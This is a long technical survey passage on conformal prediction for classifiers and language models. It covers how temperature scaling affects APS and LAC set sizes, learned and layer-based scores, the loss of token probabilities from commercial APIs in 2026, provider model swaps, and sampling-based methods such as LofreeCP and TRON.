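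Other calibration methods also enlarge APS sets. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, applied six methods to a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100. Some adjust a trained classifier, like temperature scaling, while others change the training, like label smoothing, which replaces all-or-nothing training labels with softer ones. Every method lowered ECE, from 0.088 to between 0.030 and 0.044, but enlarged the APS sets, from 4.9 labels to between 6.7 and 12.5. LAC sets showed no clear pattern. Temperature scaling made them slightly larger for one of three classifiers and slightly smaller for the other two.

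Flattening the probabilities enlarges the prediction sets, whether or not it improves calibration. An underconfident classifier needs a temperature below 1, which sharpens its probabilities and should shrink its APS sets. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that calibration flattened the probabilities of a ResNet, whose APS sets grew, but sharpened the probabilities of two other networks.

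### Why flattening enlarges APS sets

Dabah and Tirer prove that flattening unequal probabilities lowers every running total that serves as an APS score, except the total over all options, which is always 1. The threshold therefore falls too. A prediction set grows if the totals for its question fall further than the threshold does.

Suppose the threshold comes from a calibration question whose options have probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The third option is correct, so the threshold is the sum of the first three, 0.90. A new question has probabilities 0.91, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. Under the version of APS that includes the option reaching the threshold, the set holds only the first option, because 0.91 is above 0.90. At $T = 2$, the threshold falls to 0.84, but the new question's top option falls to 0.65. The top two options now total 0.81 and the top three 0.90, so the set needs three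 options.

Dabah and Tirer argue that this is the typical case because most questions have one dominant option, while the threshold comes from harder questions whose probability is already spread across the options. Their proof covers only small steps away from a hard question, at high enough temperatures, so it makes the pattern plausible but doesn't show that it must occur.

Xi and colleagues prove that the average APS set size has an upper limit that falls as the temperature falls. This doesn't show that the sets shrink, because their average size can rise while staying below a falling limit. The proof also assumes that the score distributions at two temperatures differ by some minimum amount everywhere, which can't hold at the ends of their range.

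In practice, sharpening eventually stops helping. For a ResNet18 on ImageNet, APS sets grew again as the temperature fell below about 0.2. Floating-point arithmetic had rounded the smallest probabilities to zero, so many labels had the same cumulative probability of 1 and the threshold could not separate them.

### What smaller sets can cost

Small prediction sets can meet an average coverage target while too often missing the correct answer on hard questions, as in the earlier example with arithmetic and history. Sharpened probabilities increase this risk with APS, because they make hard questions look easy and so keep their sets short.

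Dabah and Tirer measured the trade-off between set size and class coverage at temperatures from 0.3 to 2. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, higher temperatures gave larger APS sets and smaller coverage gaps on the worst-covered classes. They leave a proof of the effect on coverage gaps to later work.

They recommend using two temperatures, one to calibrate the confidence shown to users and another to build the sets. Practitioners can use the labelled data for fitting the first temperature to measure how set size and coverage change with the second. They can then choose a balance between size and coverage before computing the threshold on separate data.

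### Do the image results carry over to language models?

Xi and colleagues tested two language models, BERT and GPT-Neo-1.3B, but only as topic classifiers. They froze each model and trained a linear layer on top to sort news stories or encyclopedia entries. In these experiments, they tested only temperatures and similar corrections fitted to make the prediction sets small, so the results don't show how ordinary calibration affects the sets.

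The evidence on multimodal models is more direct but has a similar limitation. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 vision and vision-language models, including CIFAR and ImageNet classifiers built on CLIP and LLaVA. Calibration enlarged the adaptive sets and usually made coverage more even across classes. The main tests also used frozen models with a linear layer trained on their features, so they did not evaluate answers generated by LLaVA. In medical vision-language models, *LATA* (2026) found that APS sets grew with temperature while LAC sets barely changed.

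A study of text generation supports the same conclusion. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) compared five temperatures from 0.05 to 1 and chose 0.1, which gave the smallest APS sets with coverage close to the 90% target (89.7%). The researchers chose the temperature on the calibration set, and if they also used that data to set the threshold, the usual coverage guarantee does not strictly apply.

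Flattening probably enlarges APS sets for multiple-choice questions too, because the argument about dominant options doesn't depend on images. The effect is likely to be smaller, since the set for a four-option question can't contain more than four options. None of these studies measured both set size and coverage on hard questions for a language model choosing among option letters before and after ordinary temperature scaling.

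Language models add a practical problem because operators may change the temperature after computing the threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, computed LAC thresholds for eight small models at four temperatures and three levels of numerical precision. They then ran the models at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit weights. On MMLU-Pro, coverage averaged 90.2% with a threshold from the same settings, 63.9% with thresholds from other settings, and 50.8% with the worst threshold for each model.

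Thresholds set on flatter probabilities can be far too strict for sharper ones. An answer that is ten times less likely than the top one at $T = 2$ is 10,000 times less likely at $T = 0.5$. Coverage fell much less on some other datasets, and a mismatch sometimes raised it. Using the largest threshold from all the settings restored coverage in nearly every case but usually made the sets larger.

The best temperature for calibration also depends on the task. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence is 0.97 on ARC's science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A temperature fitted on one would badly miscalibrate the model on the other.

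### Temperatures fitted for small sets

Xi and colleagues propose choosing the temperature for set size instead of calibration. Their method, ConfTS, minimises the average of

$$\bigl(\hat q(T) - s_T(x,y)\bigr)^2$$

where $s_T(x,y)$ is the APS score of the true answer and $\hat q(T)$ is the threshold at that temperature. If the true answer scores far below the threshold, the set may contain options it doesn't need. If it scores far above, the set misses it by a wide margin.

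On ImageNet, ConfTS reduced APS set size by an average of 58% across six classifiers at a 90% coverage target. The fitted temperatures were between 0.52 and 0.79, so they sharpened the probabilities, the opposite of what an overconfident classifier needs for calibration. For ResNet50, the average set fell from 9.06 labels to 4.79. The reductions were smaller when there were fewer possible labels. GPT-Neo's average set fell from 3.17 labels to 2.18 with 14 encyclopedia topics, and from 2.02 to 1.91 with four news topics.

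ConfTS doesn't always find the best temperature. Xi and colleagues also fitted a version of Platt scaling with the same loss, and ResNet50's average set size fell to 2.57. As they define it, this version multiplies all logits by one number and adds another. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the method is equivalent to temperature scaling, and some temperature must give sets much smaller than ConfTS's 4.79.

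The ConfTS paper acknowledges that ConfTS may not improve conditional coverage, and Dabah and Tirer's measurements suggest that the method could worsen it. For users who mainly want small sets, LAC is a simpler choice because its sets are already small without scaling.

The temperature can also be chosen to shrink the largest prediction sets. In *Conformal Predictions for Human Action Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2025), the temperature that shrank them the most increased the average set size.

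### Learned scores and a second attempt

Changing the temperature can't move the true answer above a wrong option in the same question, but a learned score can. *Prune 'n Predict* learns its score with a small three-layer neural network. The network takes the language model's option logits and its penultimate-layer activations at the end of the prompt, and outputs new probabilities for the options.

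Training aims directly for small sets. An option is either in the set or not, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the method replaces this yes-or-no rule with a smooth curve:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(g(x,y) - \tau)}}$$

Here $g(x,y)$ is the new score, which is higher for better answers, and $\tau$ is the cut-off. A larger $\beta$ makes the curve closer to a sharp step. The sum of these values over the options approximates the set size. The loss also penalises coverage that differs from the target and rewards high scores for right answers. After training, the method computes a new cut-off on separate questions.

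The table shows results on MMLU with four options and a 95% coverage target.

| Model | Accuracy | Set size, logits | Set size, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.0% | 2.56 | 2.53 |
| Phi-3-mini | 70.3% | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.6% | 2.94 | 2.40 |

Gemma was more accurate than Llama, but its logits gave larger sets. With the learned score, Gemma's sets were smaller than Llama's, so its logits and activations together contained useful information that the softmax alone did not capture. Part of the reduction in set size came from lower coverage, which fell from 95.2% to 94.2%. The learned score made little difference for the other two models on this test.

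*Prune 'n Predict* also uses the sets to improve single answers. It prompts the model with the same question again, giving only the options in the set, relettered from A. It keeps the original answer if the set is empty, has one option or has all of them. With sets based on logits, accuracy rose significantly in 9 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, all with 10 or 15 options. In the best case, Llama's accuracy at choosing the right software tool from 15 rose from 81.4% to 87.9%. Sets based on learned scores gave 13 significant gains.

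With four options and logit-based sets, the second attempt brought no significant gains. There are fewer wrong options to remove, and the model can't answer correctly if the set has left out the right one. The coverage guarantee applies only to the set, not to the single answer chosen from it.

### Scores from inside the model

A model's output probabilities come from its final layer, but earlier layers may also hold information about whether an answer is right. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, build a score from all of them. They pass each layer's activations through the model's output layer, which turns them into next-token probabilities as if the model ended there. They then measure how much the question raises the probability of a sampled answer. For an answer with $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the sum over layers $\ell$ is

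$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p_\ell(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{p_\ell(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Only the top probability includes the question $x$. Wang and colleagues rescale the samples' sums to range from 0 to 1 within each question, then average the result with answer frequency, weighting the two equally.

Taken literally, the rescaling would rank some of the most stable answers to multiple-choice questions below less stable answers to other questions. Each sample for a multiple-choice question is a single letter. If every sample gives the same letter, the formula assigns it an internal score of 0, for an overall score of 0.5. A letter chosen in only 60% of samples can get an overall score of 0.8 if it has the strongest internal support.

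In most tests, the method still did better than SConU-Pro, an earlier conformal method based on repeated samples. The first row of the table is an average over five open models, with thresholds set on one MMLU-Pro subject and test questions taken from another. The other rows are for Qwen2.5-7B, with calibration and test questions from the same dataset and a permitted error of 30%.

| Test | Missed, SConU-Pro | Missed, layer score | Set size, SConU-Pro | Set size, layer score |
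|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, across subjects | 14.4% | 11.9% | 2.17 | 1.80 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 23.2% | 22.6% | 1.70 | 1.63 |
| TriviaQA | 21.5% | 19.2% | 2.30 | 1.98 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 22.3% | 22.6% | 2.42 | 2.09 |

Across subjects, the sets were smaller and missed the right answer less often, which suggests that the new score ranks answers better. The advantage was small within medical exams. Wang and colleagues don't claim a guarantee when the subject changes, and an 11.9% miss rate would still exceed a 10% error limit.

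### Access and labelled data

These methods have very different requirements, as the table shows. Temperature scaling can use the probabilities of all the options instead of the raw logits, because both contain the same information for this purpose.

| Method | Access to the model | Labelled questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temperature scaling | Probabilities of all options | One group for the temperature, one for the threshold |
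| Temperature fitted for small sets | Probabilities of all options | Two groups for the temperature, one for the threshold |
| Learned score | Option logits and penultimate-layer activations | A training set and a group for the threshold |
| Asking again with fewer options | A prediction set from any source and a second query | None beyond those used for the set |
| Layer score | Activations from every layer and 10 to 50 samples per question | One group for the threshold |

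Recalibrating the model and setting the threshold require separate labelled questions. Recalibration therefore leaves fewer questions for the threshold, which can also make coverage less predictable when labels are scarce. With a 90% target and 200 labelled questions, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 2.1 points if all 200 are used to set the threshold. It rises to 3.0 points if half are used to fit a temperature instead.

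## What is lost when an API returns only text?

Several methods in the last section need the probability of every option, and some need the model's activations. Companies sell their strongest models through an API, a service that accepts a prompt and returns a reply, often without probabilities. Users with labelled questions can still reach a chosen average coverage, but they lose the scores that keep prediction sets small. They also may not notice when the provider replaces the model they computed a threshold for.

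### What the providers return in late 2026

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude models | None through the OpenAI-compatible interface |
| Gemini 2.5 | Available to some existing users |
| Gemini 3 | Withdrawn |

In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove any request for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they never return probabilities. A developer who needs them has to turn off reasoning in another model or stay with an older one. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shows a working request for the 20 most probable tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano. But a user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned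 an empty list of probabilities when the request also required a fixed reply format.

The probabilities that a text-only API omits might not have helped much with models that reason before answering, since *The Cost of Reasoning* found that they predict these models' mistakes poorly.

Anthropic offers an interface that lets developers test Claude with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves that part of the reply empty. Azad and colleagues, who needed the probabilities for a benchmark, say that Anthropic's API does not provide them.

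Google's policy has changed several times. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return token probabilities. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still documents a setting that returns them for up to 20 tokens per position, but doesn't list the models that support it. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt found that the setting worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models, and asked whether this was a bug. J_Kvt was told that Google had intentionally stopped returning the probabilities for Gemini 3 models. Google has also limited Gemini 2.5 to existing users since September 2026. The setting seems to be missing from Google's newer Interactions API too, as a developer points out in *Missing logprobs support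 in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

The companies give few reasons. According to an OpenAI error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support token probabilities. The message doesn't explain why, and neither does the answer about Gemini 3 on Google's forum.

One possible motive for withholding probabilities is to prevent model extraction, in which an outsider uses a model's outputs to copy it. Probabilities reveal much more about a model than text does. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used token probabilities from OpenAI's API to reconstruct the final layer of two small, older models. But OpenAI doesn't mention extraction in its GPT-6 guide, and Anthropic doesn't mention it on its compatibility page.

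### What missing probabilities do to a set

Suppose the API answers the planet question with only "A". The software can give that answer a score of 0 and each of the other three options a score of 1, but it cannot rank Saturn above Earth.

If the model is right 70% of the time and the target is 90% coverage, the threshold has to be 1, and every set contains all four options. Breaking the ties at random reduces the average to three options while keeping 90% coverage, because each option the model didn't write enters the set two thirds of the time. The overconfident model described earlier was also right 70% of the time, but its token probabilities ranked the remaining options well enough to reach 92% coverage with only two options.

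A list truncated to the 20 most likely tokens causes a milder version of the same problem. It has room for all four answer letters, but other tokens can take up the places, such as "The" or the same letter with a space in front. A missing option's probability can't exceed the smallest one on the list, so it is probably tiny, but not necessarily zero. If two options are missing, the list doesn't show which is more likely.

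Software that treats missing probabilities as zero gives every missing option a LAC score of 1. This preserves average coverage as long as the software treats calibration questions and new ones the same way. If the true answer is missing on more than 10% of the calibration questions, a 90% target pushes the threshold to 1 and every set contains every option. If it is missing less often, the threshold can stay below 1, and the sets then leave out the true answer on the questions where it is missing. The true answer is probably missing more often with overconfident models, because they leave so little probability for letters other than their top choice.

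When answers are longer than one token, even a complete list of token probabilities doesn't give the probability of each possible answer, because the API returns alternatives only along the text the model wrote. If the reply is "It's Jupiter", the list may show how likely "Saturn" was to begin at the same point, but not the total probability of all the replies that name Saturn.

Temperature scaling fails when the probabilities of some options are missing, because it has to rescale the probabilities of all options together. The learned score and the layer score from the last section need activations, which text-only APIs don't return. A user can still correct a model's stated confidence with Platt scaling, but this wouldn't change the prediction sets if it applies the same increasing curve to every score.

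Users are also losing control of the sampling temperature. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any value below 1 through the compatibility interface, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* state that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values. This restricts methods based on answer frequency. It also has a small benefit. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that changing the temperature after computing a threshold could greatly reduce coverage, and users of these models can no longer do this.

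### When the provider changes the model

A conformal threshold belongs to one model. With an API, the provider decides which model answers a request, and the same model name can lead to different models over time. Google documents several examples from 2026:

| Date | Name in the request | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | gemini-pro-latest | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| 9 March | gemini-3-pro-preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
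| 8 October | gemini-3.5-flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| 8 October | gemini-3.7-flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |

A user might expect "latest" to change, but the other three names look like fixed versions. Although Google announced all of these changes, a program that uses one of the names would keep running without an error and keep building its prediction sets with the old threshold.

The new model may be more accurate and still give worse coverage. The overconfident model from earlier gave its options probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005, and a threshold of 0.97 included the top two. Suppose the provider replaces it with a model that is right 80% of the time instead of 70%, and gives its options 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003. The second option now scores 0.98, just above the threshold, so every set shrinks to one answer and coverage falls from 92% to 80%.

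Providers sometimes change their APIs without warning. In October 2025, developers wrote in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning token probabilities overnight and that they could find no announcement. One of them could still get the probabilities through Vertex AI. In early 2026, users reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that Vertex AI had stopped returning them for Gemini 3 and 3.1. In both cases the API returned an error, so nobody could have unknowingly kept using a wrong threshold. These reports don't show that providers silently change a model's answers.

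Google's API returns the version of the model that wrote each reply, so software can check it and stop if it changes. OpenAI's format has a field that identifies the system configuration behind a reply, but Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface always leaves it empty. OpenAI also offers dated model versions, but these expire. It has announced that it will shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, after which a threshold computed for that version will be useless.

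The most direct check is to measure coverage again on new labelled questions. With 100 questions, chance alone moves the result by about three percentage points, so the check can reveal a drop from 90% to 80% but not a drop from 90% to 87%.

### A benchmark that needs token probabilities

The study by Azad and colleagues, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, shows what researchers can measure with token probabilities and what they have to do when they don't have them. It included 16 models with token probabilities. Fourteen were open models from the Llama 4, Gemma 3, InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5, Molmo and Pixtral families. The other two, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, were the only commercial models the researchers found that provided token probabilities.

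Each model had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the 16 models at the 90% coverage target.

| Dataset | Options, up to | Accuracy | LAC set | Margin set | APS set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 5 | 53% to 90% | 1.0 to 2.5 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 2.5 to 3.4 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 6 | 49% to 82% | 1.3 to 3.0 | 1.5 to 4.1 | 3.1 to 4.3 |
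| MMMU (college subjects) | 5 | 32% to 58% | 2.5 to 4.1 | 3.0 to 4.3 | 3.2 to 4.3 |
| WorldMedQA-V (clinical images) | 6 | 28% to 64% | 2.8 to 4.8 | 3.7 to 5.2 | 3.7 to 4.8 |
| MathVision (visual maths) | 6 | 17% to 38% | 3.8 to 5.1 | 4.4 to 5.4 | 3.9 to 5.1 |
| MMMU-Pro (harder version of MMMU) | 10 | 11% to 34% | 6.8 to 9.2 | 7.8 to 9.1 | 7.4 to 9.4 |

LAC produced the smallest sets on average for every model. APS sets were particularly large on the easiest dataset, ScienceQA, partly because they contained the right answer more often than required. For 11 of the 16 models, they did so at least 97% of the time.

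On MMMU-Pro, the prediction sets were of little use. Random scores would put about nine of the ten options in each set, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's LAC sets held 9.2 on average. Even the best model, InternVL3-8B, ruled out only about three options per question.

The third score, the margin, is the difference between the two highest probabilities:

$$s(x,y) = p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x)$$

As printed, this formula can't have produced the published results. It doesn't depend on the candidate $y$, so all the options of a question would get the same score, and each set would contain either all of the options or none. Yet InternVL3-8B's margin sets on ScienceQA held 1.0 options on average and included the correct answer for 92.0% of the questions. The software probably used the gap between the top option and each candidate.

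In Azad and colleagues' results on WorldMedQA-V, 15 of the 16 models had larger prediction sets with the margin score than with LAC. These set sizes don't support their recommendation to use the margin score for medical questions, where two diagnoses often compete.

The paper also reports entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one option. Overconfident models therefore have low entropy too, although the paper interprets low entropy as better calibration. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest average entropy, 0.071, which means that its top option had an average probability of roughly 95% or more, but it was right on only 54.3% of the questions. InternVL3-8B had an entropy of 0.612, with slightly higher accuracy and smaller LAC sets than Gemma (3.2 options compared with 3.7).

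### Asking the model to rate every option

For models that return only text, Azad and colleagues asked the model to write a likelihood for every option in a fixed format, and used these numbers in place of the token probabilities. This gives a score for the options the model did not choose, which a bare answer does not provide.

The substitute was tested on GPT-4o mini because its real token probabilities were available for comparison. The table shows two measures of correlation, which are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. Pearson's measures how closely the numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well their rankings agree. The last column shows the model's accuracy on the main benchmark.

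| Dataset | Questions | Pearson | Spearman | Average token probability | Average stated likelihood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 112 | 0.326 | 0.462 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 68.2% |
| MathVision | 65 | 0.211 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 24.4% |
| MMMU | 36 | 0.474 | 0.711 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 52.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | 119 | 0.044 | 0.058 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 26.0% |
| ScienceQA | 120 | 0.377 | 0.661 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 71.5% |

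Azad and colleagues call this agreement "moderate-to-strong", citing the highest value of each measure. Both values come from MMMU, where they had only 36 questions, so the true Pearson correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Averaged over the five datasets, the correlations were weak to moderate, at 0.287 and 0.413. There was almost no relation on MMMU-Pro, and they don't report a comparison for the medical questions.

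Spearman's correlation is the more relevant of the two because LAC sets depend on the order of the scores. The averages in the table are too high to include every option, since the probabilities of all the options in a question would average at most 0.5. The comparison must therefore use one option per question, presumably the chosen one, so the correlation doesn't measure whether the model's ratings put the other options in a sensible order, which also affects the sets.

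Stated likelihoods can agree poorly with token probabilities without being worse. On AI2D and ScienceQA, the stated likelihoods average almost the same as the model's accuracy, while the token probabilities average more than 20 points too high. The stated likelihoods are also closer to the accuracy on MMMU and MMMU-Pro. This comparison is rough because the accuracies come from the full datasets and the averages from small samples. But it matches Dang and colleagues' finding that stated probabilities were often better calibrated than token probabilities in OpenAI's models, though worse at finding errors.

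A better test would build sets from both kinds of number on the same questions and compare their sizes, but the published results don't allow this. GPT-4o mini's sets from stated likelihoods have the same average sizes on all six datasets: 1.93 options with LAC, 2.35 with APS and 2.62 with the margin score. Claude Haiku 4.5's average sizes are also identical across the datasets, as are both models' accuracy and coverage. Real results would almost certainly differ between a school science test and a professional exam with twice as many options. The most likely cause is a copying error, and these figures can't support any conclusion.

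Only the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash differ between datasets. The next table compares its LAC sets with those of whichever of the 16 models came closest to it in accuracy.

| Dataset | Gemini's accuracy | Set size, stated likelihoods | Closest model | Its accuracy | Set size, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 72% | 3.00 | GPT-4o mini | 71.5% | 1.8 |
| AI2D | 83% | 2.77 | InternVL3-8B | 81.8% | 1.3 |
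| MMMU | 82% | 2.78 | InternVL3-8B | 58.1% | 2.5 |
| WorldMedQA-V | 53% | 3.83 | Gemma 3 12B | 53.0% | 4.0 |
| MathVision | 25% | 5.18 | Gemma 3 4B | 24.7% | 4.7 |
| MMMU-Pro | 33% | 9.13 | Llama 4 Scout | 34.0% | 7.2 |

The prediction sets from stated likelihoods were larger on five of the six datasets. On MMMU, Gemini was right far more often than InternVL3-8B and still had larger sets. Higher coverage explains some of the difference, since Gemini's sets covered 97% of the questions on four datasets. It can't explain the results on ScienceQA and MathVision, where the two models had similar coverage. Ties in the stated likelihoods probably contribute too, because models tend to state the same few round numbers.

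This evidence is weak because it compares different models and the tests were small. All of Gemini's published figures are consistent with only 60 test questions per dataset. But it suggests that users who have only the likelihoods a model states get larger prediction sets.

### Coverage without probabilities

Azad and colleagues contradict themselves on whether conformal prediction keeps its coverage guarantee when it uses stated likelihoods instead of token probabilities. They write in their appendix that it does, but in their discussion of limitations they write that such methods lack the formal guarantees that come with token probabilities.

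The appendix is right, because the rank argument holds whatever the scores mean. A likelihood that the model generates as text can therefore serve just as well as one from the softmax. Even the crude scores of 0 and 1 from the planet example would reach the target, though the sets would be very large. Hobor et al. and Epstein et al. had already relied on this when they corrected intervals that commercial models produced as text.

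The guarantee also holds when the model rates Jupiter at 70% in one reply and 60% in the next, provided the software queries the model once per question, both during calibration and afterwards. Averaging five replies per question during calibration, then using only one reply afterwards, would break the guarantee.

Some models often fail to state a usable number. One safe rule is to give every option a score of 0 when this happens, which puts all of them in the prediction set. If the software instead discards such questions during calibration but has to answer them in use, the threshold is based on an easier group of questions, and coverage can fall below the target.

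All of this assumes the user has a list of options for the model to rate. For an open-ended question, the candidates also have to come from the model's own replies. If none of those replies contains the right answer, the prediction set won't contain it either, whatever the threshold.

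## Can repeated sampling replace the missing probabilities?

Even if an API returns only text, a user can send the same prompt thirty times and count how often each answer appears. In tests on older models, prediction sets based on these frequencies were often about as small as sets based on token probabilities, and sometimes smaller. But for an open-ended question, the set can contain only answers that the model gave, and overconfidence makes the right answer less likely to be among them.

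### How many samples a frequency needs

The simplest frequency-based score replaces the probability in the LAC score with $F(y)$, the share of samples that give answer $y$. The score is then $1 - F(y)$.

Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, worked out what it would cost to recover the probability itself. To estimate it within a margin $\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence, the number of samples has to be at least

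$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96}{2\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Estimating a probability with a margin of error of one percentage point requires 9,604 samples per question in the worst case, when the probability is 50%. A probability of 5% or 95% needs about 1,800, which is still far too many. With 30 samples, the worst-case margin is 18 points.

However, conformal prediction depends only on the order of the scores, so Su and colleagues settle for a few dozen samples. To check that frequency roughly preserves the order, they drew 20 answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Llama-2-7B. Answers that appeared more often had a higher token probability on average.

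Estimates from sampling are noisier for a single question than for an average over many questions. In the planet example, the model gave Jupiter a probability of 0.50 and Saturn 0.42. If the software drew 30 samples, Saturn would appear more often than Jupiter about 30% of the time. This noise can make the prediction sets larger, but it doesn't lower average coverage if the software draws the same number of samples for calibration questions and new ones.

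### Breaking ties with LofreeCP

With so few samples, many answers tie. Suppose two questions each have an answer that appears four times in ten, and the other six replies all agree with each other for the first question but are all different for the second. Both answers have a score of 0.6, although the model is much less certain about the second question. Ties also occur within a question, when two answers appear equally often.

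Su and colleagues' method, LofreeCP, adds one term for each kind of tie:

$$s(x,y) = -F(y) + \lambda_1 H(x) - \lambda_2 S(y)$$

$H(x)$ is the entropy of the answer frequencies, scaled so that it is 0 when all samples agree and 1 when they all differ. It is 0.29 for the first question above and 0.76 for the second. $S(y)$ measures how similar in meaning an answer is to the most frequent one. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ come from separate validation questions. As written, the formula can rank a close runner-up above the most frequent answer, because it doesn't count the most frequent answer's similarity to itself.

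When the sampled answers to a question vary widely, the entropy term makes it harder for any of them to enter the set. This makes the sets smaller with less risk of excluding a right answer, because Su and colleagues found that such questions more often had no right answer among the samples. It also makes the sets smaller for some of the questions that are hardest for the model.

The table shows average set sizes for Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023. "Standard" is split conformal prediction using the model's own probabilities, and CLM (conformal language modelling) is a more elaborate method that also needs those probabilities.

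| Dataset | Permitted error | LofreeCP | Standard | CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 20% | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| TriviaQA | 25% | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| TriviaQA | 30% | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| WebQuestions | 35% | 5.33 | 4.61 | 4.54 |
| WebQuestions | 40% | 2.68 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| WebQuestions | 50% | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.27 |

LofreeCP had the smallest sets in every row except the one for WebQuestions, a dataset of questions people asked a search engine, at the strictest error rate, where both other methods had smaller sets. Its advantage elsewhere was mostly modest, and part of it may come from its two tuned weights, since the standard score has none. Its coverage was also somewhat more even across set sizes. At a 25% error rate on TriviaQA, coverage in the worst group of set sizes was 74.5% with LofreeCP and 70.0% with the standard score.

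All of these error rates are high. If no sample for a calibration question is right, LofreeCP gives the right answer an infinite score. If this happens on a larger share of questions than the permitted error rate, the threshold also becomes infinite, and each set contains every answer the model gave.

### Two thresholds for video questions

TRON, which Wang and colleagues developed for questions about videos, also calibrates the number of samples. It works as follows:

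1. For each calibration question, count how many answers the model gives until the first right one.
2. Sort these counts and take the one at the conformal position for a permitted error $\alpha$. This is the number of answers to sample for every new question.
3. Group the sampled answers by meaning, using a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The score of a calibration question is one minus the frequency of its right answer.
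4. Compute a second threshold from these scores for a permitted error $\beta$, and keep only the answers to a new question that pass it.

Suppose nine calibration questions needed 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 6 and 14 answers. With $\alpha$ at 20%, the software uses the eighth number in this list, so it samples six answers to each new question.

The right answer can go missing because the model never gives it, or because the second threshold removes it. With both levels at 10%, the samples include a right answer at least 90% of the time, and the filter keeps it in at least 90% of those cases. This gives a coverage of at least 81%, or an error of at most 19%. In general, the bound is

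$$1 - (1-\alpha)(1-\beta) = \alpha + \beta - \alpha\beta$$

Wang and colleagues tested eight models, now several generations old, on two multiple-choice datasets (Video-MME and NExT-QA) and two open-ended ones (MUSIC-AVQA and MSVD). The table shows average set sizes at the 19% level after merging answers with the same meaning. The accuracy of the most frequent answer is in brackets.

| Model | Video-MME | NExT-QA | MUSIC-AVQA | MSVD |
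|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA-7B | 2.81 (38%) | 2.68 (46%) | 1.97 (79%) | 1.63 (78%) |
| VideoLLaMA-13B | 2.58 (45%) | 2.37 (47%) | 1.59 (79%) | 1.63 (79%) |
| PandaGPT-7B | 2.70 (43%) | 2.10 (51%) | 2.02 (82%) | 1.12 (77%) |
| PandaGPT-13B | 2.24 (49%) | 2.20 (59%) | 2.03 (83%) | 2.21 (86%) |
| NExT-GPT | 2.43 (43%) | 2.45 (43%) | 2.20 (80%) | 1.70 (84%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.22 (72%) | 1.17 (71%) | 1.55 (86%) | 1.08 (87%) |
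| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.15 (73%) | 1.15 (76%) | 1.59 (85%) | 1.10 (87%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.14 (73%) | 1.08 (83%) | 1.43 (86%) | 1.21 (86%) |

The errors stayed within the bound. For the first four models on Video-MME, they were between 17.7% and 18.1%.

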